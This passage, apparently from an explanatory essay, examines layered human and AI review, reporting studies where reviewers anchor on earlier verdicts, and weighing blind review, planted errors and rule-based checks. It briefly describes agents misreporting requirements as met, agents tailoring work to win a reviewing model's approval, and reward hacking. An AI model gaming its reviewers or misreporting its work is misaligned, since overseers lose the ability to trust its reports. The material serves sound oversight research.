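Jain and colleagues repeated the study with raters who had more practice and whose unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Showing these raters only the evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate overall.

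*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later study, suggests that the problem extends beyond fact-checking. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. One kind of help showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale. The other split the task into parts and filled in most of them.

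| | Three possible answers | Task split into parts |
|---|---|---|
| People right overall, without and with help | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| AI errors that people missed, without and with help | 63.3% → 79.4% | 63.8% → 78.2% |

In Shi and colleagues' study, people missed many more of the AI's errors, but overall accuracy barely changed, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem. The increase is as large as if people had copied the AI on about 40 to 44 per cent of the questions it got wrong. However, the researchers didn't assign the conditions at random, and they defined an AI error by the model's own separate answer, which wasn't always the advice that people saw. Xu and colleagues used a similar method on questions where the AI was unsure. Their raters gained 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right and showed no significant change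 where they were wrong.

People who check an AI agent have a harder job, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people, on an agent that browses the web. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the people affected noticed the estimate.

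In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work from different kinds of summary. They caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so part of that gap may be due to chance. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

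For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements into a new display with links to the evidence. People found errors faster but were only slightly more accurate, making 37 correct judgments out of 48, compared with 35 using the old display. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7. The display marked requirements as met based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, people saw a green tick.

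### What a designer expects and what may happen

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 wrong. A second AI reviews every decision, and then a supervisor reviews every decision along with the second AI's verdict. Each reviewer would miss 20 per cent of the errors when working alone. If their misses were independent, about 40 errors would survive both reviews (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2). The nuclear handbook's equations give higher figures if each reviewer depends on the one before.

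| Dependence on the layer below | Miss rate of each reviewer | Errors left after the AI reviewer | Errors left after the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Moderate | 31% | 314 | 99 |
| High | 60% | 600 | 360 |

When dependence is high, nine times as many errors survive as the designer expected. Adding more layers of the same kind wouldn't easily make up the difference, since six reviewers in a row would still leave 47 errors.

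High dependence is a plausible assumption for each link. When GPT-4.1 saw a classifier's wrong labels, it missed as many extra errors as if it had copied 48 per cent of those labels. The figure for the people in Shi and colleagues' study was 40 to 44 per cent. But those experiments measured separate links in different systems. The errors that reach the supervisor have also fooled two AI models, so they may be unusually hard to spot, which would leave more than 360. On the other hand, a supervisor who knows the customer or takes a complaint by phone has information that neither model had.

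More errors survive if the supervisor reviews only the claims that the AI reviewer flags. Every error the AI reviewer approves then remains, however good the supervisor is. At least 200 errors survive if the two AI models are independent, and at least 600 if they are highly dependent.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

A verdict used in training has a more lasting effect than a decision on an insurance claim, which the insurer can still reopen. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare or score a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. In a layered system, the score comes from the top layer's verdict, so training rewards the model for an error that no layer notices.

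Suppose that of every 100 outputs from a model, 90 are sound, 5 have obvious errors, and 5 have errors that no layer can detect. Developers then train the model to imitate only the approved outputs. The obvious errors disappear, and the error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 5. But the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 50 to 100 per cent, because only the undetectable ones are left. The company would see every output approved, including those with errors.

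Invisible errors can also become more common with each round of review. If overseers wrongly reject a tenth of the sound outputs in each round but none of those with invisible errors, the outputs with invisible errors will make up 14 per cent of the total after ten rounds and 31 per cent after twenty. This could happen if, for example, reviewers prefer a confident invented answer to an honest "I don't know".

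These figures come from arithmetic, not from a training experiment. Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues warn that flawed human judgments can reward work that only looks good, but they give this as a reason for their research, not as a finding. Wen and colleagues add that the model that predicts people's preferences usually stays fixed while the model being trained improves. The improving model can then learn to exploit mistakes in the predictions, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

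Testing the trained model won't reveal the problem if the same judges grade the test. *Pramana* (2026) points out that measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers. When those are incomplete, a company needs a stronger judge, and then has to measure that judge's accuracy too.

Some checks can avoid this by not using a model at all. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discusses systems where an agent keeps improving itself and an AI judge decides which changes to keep. It recommends surrounding the judge with fixed rules whose rejections the judge can't override. This works for errors that a programmer can define in advance. The paper has no mechanical solution for other errors, such as a judge ranking a trivial flaw above a serious one.

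### Why AI reviewers may differ from human ones

Some reasons to expect trouble in layered AI oversight still come only from human institutions. Auditors adapt their working papers to suit the person who will review them, and AI agents might do the same for the model that reviews their work, especially if training rewards them for winning approval. Federal appeal judges apparently reversed lower-court decisions less often when their caseload surged, and a person who supervises thousands of AI decisions may well overturn them less often too. The studies of layered oversight described here tested neither possibility.

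The comparison with human reviewers may also be too pessimistic. An AI judge has no social or career reason to defer to an earlier verdict, although it may defer for other reasons. Developers can hide the earlier verdict by deleting a line from the judge's prompt, whereas a laboratory has to find an examiner who hasn't heard it. Developers can also run identical copies of a judge on the same case, with and without the earlier verdict, and measure how much the verdict swayed it. This kind of test is slower with people, and the researchers in the skin-biopsy trial had to wait at least a year for their pathologists to forget the slides.

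Resetting a model is just as easy. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review by the same model worked better in a fresh session than in the session that had produced the first review. The test used one model and synthetic Korean documents. An earlier finding that a fresh session also beat a single review did not replicate.

However, a reset removes useful memories along with the misleading ones, and AI reviewers already have trouble keeping track of old problems. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested code review over several rounds, found that models most often missed defects because they forgot ones the programmer hadn't yet fixed (25.1 per cent of misses). A model in a fresh session would need to be given a list of those defects, and that list would contain the earlier reviewer's verdicts.

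## Review designs that keep the second judgment independent

Removing an earlier verdict from an AI judge's prompt prevents only the misses caused by seeing that verdict. Each of the seven designs in the table addresses some causes of missed errors but not others.

| Design | What the second reviewer sees | Causes it reduces | Causes it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review with arbitration | The evidence, but not the first verdict | Anchoring, deference, steered attention | Incomplete records, shared blind spots |
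| Recording a judgment first | The evidence, then the first verdict | Anchoring, steered attention | Deference once the verdict appears, shared blind spots |
| Evidence without the verdict | The material behind the first verdict | Incomplete records, anchoring | Reduced effort, shared blind spots |
| Re-performance of a random sample | The original sources only | Incomplete records, anchoring | Shared blind spots, and all errors outside the sample |
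| Planted errors | Ordinary cases, a few with known errors | Reduced effort | Most others, though it can measure them |
| Different training or models | Usually whatever the first reviewer saw | Shared blind spots | Incomplete records, and anchoring if the verdict is visible |
| Fixed mechanical checks | Only the details that a rule tests | Anchoring, deference, reduced effort | Any error that no rule covers |

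### Blind review with arbitration

When the crime laboratory in Houston, Texas, compares bullets and cartridge cases, the second examiner can usually read the first one's notes and conclusions. In some cases, managers mask them to make the review blind (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). If the two examiners reach different conclusions, they discuss their reasons, and if they still can't agree, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently. Of the first 40 blind verifications, 8 led to a discussion and none needed a third examiner.

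Discussion takes fewer resources than arbitration, but it can bring back the influence that the masking removed, especially if one examiner is senior to the other. In a European field study of the same kind of work, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, the odds of disagreement were about five times higher when the second examiner was blind. If 5 per cent of non-blind reviews ended in disagreement, about 21 per cent of blind ones would. The difference was larger when the first examiner had the higher professional status.

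Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon visible verification. They consider it worse than ineffective because it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. They cite a 2023 proficiency test in which an examiner wrongly matched a bullet to a gun, and a colleague who knew his conclusion verified it "without any further discussion".

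The field study used real cases, so nobody knew which examiner was right when two disagreed. Some of the extra disagreements may have been the blind examiner's mistakes. Where researchers knew the answers, the results were mixed. Blind second readers in the Netherlands found more cancers but recalled more healthy women, and blind readings of skin biopsies were no more accurate once combined. There is therefore stronger evidence that blinding increases disagreement than that it improves verdicts.

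An arbiter can also anchor on the first opinion if she knows which came first. Managers can avoid this by giving her both opinions without names or dates.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the first one

A second reviewer can also write down her own judgment before reading the earlier verdict. Forensic scientists developed this method for a related problem, in which a suspect's fingerprint or DNA profile influences how an examiner reads the crime-scene evidence, as happened in the Mayfield case. Under *sequential unmasking*, which a group of scientists proposed in 2008, examiners analyse and document the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's sample. They may change their analysis later if they record the changes.

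Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this was too permissive, because documenting a biased change doesn't make it any less biased. In their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, examiners also record how confident they are in their first analysis, and the laboratory limits later changes. It could allow only a set number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let them revise doubtful observations freely, but require a blind review by someone else before they change one they were sure of. If an examiner marks many observations as doubtful, several colleagues could analyse the evidence separately and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's sample.

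A pathologist could review a colleague's diagnosis the same way. She would grade the mole and note her confidence before reading the colleague's report, then explain any change to her grade. If she moved from a confident class II to class IV, the laboratory could send the slide to a third pathologist. Comparing her two grades would also show how much the report had influenced her. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on AI recommendations at work, had people choose before seeing the recommendation for this reason. Otherwise, when a worker and the AI agreed, the researchers couldn't have told whether the worker had followed the recommendation or would have made the same choice without it.

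According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on working from evidence to suspect partly in response to the findings about Mayfield. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) offers laboratories a worksheet for a later version of the method.

Few studies have tested such designs directly, and one had discouraging results. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, asked 308 people, most of them without relevant experience, to assess the risk that a convicted rapist would reoffend. Everyone applied a standard risk scale and then decided how closely to follow its result. Irrelevant details about the case made people depart further from that result. Reading those details after applying the scale instead of before did not reduce the effect. The data were about six times as likely if the order made no difference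 as if it helped.

However, these people read the details before making their own assessment. They had filled in the scale beforehand, but they hadn't committed to a judgment they would later have to defend or change. The details were also background facts, not another assessor's verdict. The experiment is therefore good evidence against merely rearranging a file, but much weaker evidence against having reviewers record a judgment first.

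An AI judge would need two separate calls, one to record its judgment and another to read the earlier verdict. In a study by Tapwal and colleagues, judges locked their notes before scoring but could see the misleading labels throughout. The researchers expected the extra steps to add a modest overhead but didn't measure it. For human reviewers, the main drawback is that each has to do a complete review before benefiting from the first one.

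### Passing on the evidence

Hiding the first verdict helps little if the reviewer has no other evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), three AI judges' F1 scores rose from about 0.2 to between 0.34 and 0.48 when they could read the source text.

If the first reviewer chooses which evidence to pass on, though, the second will inherit any gaps. The auditor who never visited the fifth warehouse would have passed on her own count sheets for four warehouses and the company's sheet for the fifth. It is safer for the second reviewer, or software the first can't alter, to collect the evidence from its source.

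Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, built such a system for AI agents that configure computer networks. After the agents make their changes, separate software queries the routers and stores the replies with their source and time. Of 45 test runs, 32 left the network in the required state. A check based only on the agents' command logs couldn't confirm any of the 32, while a check based on the routers' replies confirmed them all and identified the 13 failures.

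A status label can also convey a verdict to the reviewer. Shah and colleagues gave AI judges an incomplete record of internet standards that listed obsolete documents as "in force", and the judges accepted answers that cited them. When the researchers kept the entry but introduced it as an unverified note from an automated tagger, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18 of the 24 obsolete citations instead of 1, and GPT-5.5 caught all 24 instead of 9. Gemma 4 still caught only 2. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped much less. A company that has to pass on such labels should at least state where they came from and how reliable they are, although the "unverified" heading also brought back some false alarms.

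The original evidence takes longer to read than a summary, and somebody has to remove the conclusions from it. Removing them is easy when the verdict is a single database field, but harder when a pathologist has mixed the diagnosis into her description of the slide.

### Redoing a random sample

An organisation that doesn't have the resources to repeat all of its work can repeat some of it. In *re-performance*, the reviewer starts from the original sources and doesn't open the first reviewer's file until she has finished. An auditor who did this for the bicycle company would begin with its leases and discover the fifth warehouse.

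Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims, reviews them in the usual way, and then has experts redo 200 at random. If 8 of those are wrong, the best estimate is that 400 of the 10,000 are wrong, though the true number could plausibly be from about 170 to 770. The insurer has corrected only 8 of them. If the experts find no errors, the insurer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1.5 per cent of the claims are wrong, but that could still be nearly 150 claims.

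Re-performing a case costs about as much as deciding it the first time, or more if experts do it, so re-performance is mainly a way to estimate how many errors survive. The sample has to include claims that every earlier layer approved without comment, since nobody would otherwise look at them again. The estimate will be too low if the experts tend to miss the same errors as the first reviewers.

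### Planted errors

An organisation that plants errors already knows the answer, so it doesn't have to rely on an expert's opinion. Airport security is the best-known example. Real bombs are so rare that an officer may never see one, so many airports use software that inserts images of weapons and explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this is meant to improve detection and to identify officers who miss too many threats. Regulators in many countries require it. Some of the inserted images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

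At the Houston laboratory, staff in a separate quality division plant whole cases. They invent a suspect, prepare samples with a known answer and submit them in a real police officer's name, aiming for about 5 per cent of the caseload. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 planted cases, all satisfactorily by the laboratory's standards, and had recognised 51 as tests. Sometimes handwriting too neat for a police officer gave the case away, and one examiner became suspicious because a gun "smelled familiar". Analysts who correctly identify a planted case receive a gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar.

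The disguise matters because, according to *Blind testing in firearms*, analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on disguised samples than on declared ones.

In one planted case in Houston, two layers of review missed a ticked box on a drug envelope, which meant that a fingerprint test was needed. A supervisor was supposed to notice the tick and request the test, and the analyst was supposed to check that the request had been made. The laboratory responded by adding a third person to look for the tick, which may help less than expected if that person relies on the other two.

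In 2018 the laboratory spent about $29,000 on supplies for planted blood samples, but only about $1,100 on all its other planted cases. Staff time probably costs more, since Hundl and colleagues think a programme like this needs at least two full-time employees. Organisations also have to keep planted material out of real records. Houston keeps an internal list of its planted DNA profiles so that nobody enters them in the national database.

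### Reviewers who make different mistakes

Different training helps most when the second reviewer has a skill that the first lacks. Skin specialists corrected more of general pathologists' errors than other general pathologists did, and senior and junior auditors caught different kinds of mistakes. The benefit has been smaller with AI models. Nine AI judges from seven companies were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

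Using different models also can't make up for misleading evidence that all of them trust. Shah and colleagues used four judges from three developers. When the judges read the faulty record, they caught at most 19 of the 24 obsolete citations between them, and that total assumes no two judges caught the same one. Gemini alone caught 23 without the record.

An organisation should choose its second reviewer by testing candidates on errors that the first reviewer has missed. Suppose one candidate misses 15 per cent of all errors but 60 per cent of those that get past the first reviewer, while another misses 25 per cent of all errors but only 35 per cent of those that get past the first reviewer. The second candidate looks worse on an ordinary test but would catch more of the errors that the first reviewer missed. She may also raise more false alarms, so the test should include work without errors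 too.

### Fixed mechanical checks

A computer program can check whether a dose is within the permitted range or whether a total adds up. It applies the same rule no matter who has already approved the work.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark. They made four altered copies of each of six sound dossiers of evidence about computer networks. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, and another contained output attributed to a command that wasn't on the approved list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw output from a device. Each verifier assessed every dossier three times without knowing which had been altered. Both accepted all 24 altered dossiers every time. The rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six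 sound ones.

The researchers had written the checker's rules in advance for exactly those four defects, and they didn't show the rules to the verifiers. The checker would have accepted a dossier with a fifth kind of defect, so the test doesn't show that fixed rules are better at judging evidence in general. Both verifiers came from one developer, and another company's model might have done better. But the defects were visible in the text, and a second model that accepted the same 24 dossiers added no protection. Once an organisation can describe a defect exactly, it should write a rule for it rather than rely on an AI judge to notice it.

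Rules also take little compute to run. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) added fixed checks to an AI agent that answered questions by searching for information. One check tested whether the answer appeared in the search results. In their small pilot, the fixed checks made eight of the nine corrections without any extra calls to a model. They also point out that a fixed check misses any error its rule doesn't describe. Somebody has to write the rules and update them when the work changes.

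### When blinding isn't worth it

There are at least three legitimate reasons for a verifier to know the first conclusion, though Scurich and Albright see none. An earlier verdict is often right, so a reviewer who can't see it loses useful information. She may raise more false alarms. She also has to repeat work the first reviewer already did well, which is hard to justify on a ward where every double check takes up a second nurse.

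An accurate earlier finding can help a second reviewer. When Shah and colleagues' four judges read only the documents, each wrongly rejected between 6 and 9 of 48 older standards that were still in force. With the complete record, three of them rejected none, and Claude Opus 4.5 rejected four.

Blinding is worthwhile if it prevents enough errors to justify the extra disputes it creates. Suppose a first layer gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and an arbiter settles every dispute and is right 90 per cent of the time. A second reviewer who sees the first verdict misses 60 of those errors and wrongly disputes 2 per cent of the 900 correct verdicts. If she reviews the cases blind, she misses only 20 errors but wrongly disputes 10 per cent of the correct verdicts.

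Blinding then sends 112 more cases to the arbiter, of which 40 are errors and 72 are sound verdicts. The arbiter corrects 36 of the errors but wrongly overturns about 7 of the sound verdicts, so about 29 fewer errors remain, at a rate of 3.9 extra arbitrations per error prevented. Blinding is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than 3.9 arbitrations.

In general, let *e* be the share of first verdicts that are wrong, *M* the fall in the miss rate under blinding, *G* the rise in the share of sound verdicts that the reviewer disputes, and *a* the share of disputes that the arbiter settles correctly. Then, for each case reviewed,

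extra arbitrations = *e* × *M* + (1 − *e*) × *G*

errors prevented = *a* × *e* × *M* − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *e*) × *G*

The break-even point is the first quantity divided by the second. It rises steeply as the first layer improves.

| Wrong first verdicts per 1,000 | Extra arbitrations | Errors prevented | Arbitrations per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 112 | 28.8 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 96 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
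| 30 | 90 | 3.0 | 29 |
| 20 | 86 | −0.6 | Never breaks even |

In this example, if fewer than about 22 first verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, blinding adds more errors than it prevents, because the correct verdicts the arbiter overturns outnumber the extra errors she corrects. A better arbiter would lower that threshold.

The duplicated work can take more time than the arbitrations. If blind review takes five minutes longer per case, 1,000 cases need 83 extra hours. The 112 arbitrations take another 56 hours at half an hour each. With 100 wrong first verdicts, the total comes to almost five hours for each error prevented, which is little time to prevent a missed cancer but a lot to prevent a misspelt product description. An organisation could use blind review only for its riskiest cases, much as Zhao and colleagues recommend for nurses' double checks.

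### Measuring the effect in an AI pipeline

A company can measure how much seeing an earlier verdict affects its AI reviewers. Suppose one model does the work, a first judge approves or rejects it, and a second judge reviews the approvals.

1. Plant a varied set of known errors in the work, and list them in a log that neither judge can read.
2. Run the first judge as usual and keep the errors that it approves.
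3. Assign each of these errors at random to blind or visible-verdict review. The second judge's prompt should be identical in both arms except for the first judge's approval.
4. Put sound items through the same process to count false alarms.
5. Compare the two miss rates, then remove the planted items before they reach a customer or a training set.

The number of errors needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the second judge misses 20 per cent of errors under blind review, and the company wants to detect a rise to 30 per cent when the verdict is visible. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size (80 per cent *power*), using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The standard approximation for each arm is

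*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much the two miss rates would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference to detect. Detecting a rise in the miss rate to 25 per cent would take about 1,090 errors in each arm, and detecting a rise to 40 per cent would take about 80.

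The two arms together need 580 errors that the first judge has approved. If the first judge approves one planted error in five, the company has to plant about 2,900. The company could save effort by attaching false approvals to errors that the first judge would have caught, but those are probably easier to catch, so the second judge's miss rate would look too low.

The test can also be smaller with AI judges, because fresh copies can review the same error with and without seeing the verdict. Suppose that seeing the verdict changes the result from caught to missed for 12 of every 100 errors, and from missed to caught for 2. The test would then need about 110 errors, each reviewed twice.

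The company should count an error as caught only if the second judge identifies that specific error. In Shah and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5, with no record to consult, objected to 19 of 48 answers that correctly cited the current standard, though it never called those standards obsolete. If any objection counts as a catch, a judge that objects this often will seem to catch errors it hasn't noticed.

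The errors should also be varied, since a small set can give a misleading result. In a pilot by Shah and colleagues, Claude caught 11 obsolete citations from the documents alone and still caught 10 of them with the faulty record. In the main test, which used a mostly different set, it caught 17 from the documents alone and only 9 with the faulty record.

Even a test with 290 errors in each arm may be too small to settle whether blinding is worth the cost. If the second judge missed 58 errors under blind review and 87 with the verdict visible, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 17. Suppose that a tenth of first verdicts are wrong, the arbiter is the same as before, and blinding leads the judge to dispute another 2 per cent of the correct first verdicts. Preventing one error would then take between 3 and 23 extra arbitrations.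 If an error cost a company ten times as much as an arbitration, the company would know that the visible verdict was causing misses, but it would need a larger test to decide whether to hide it.
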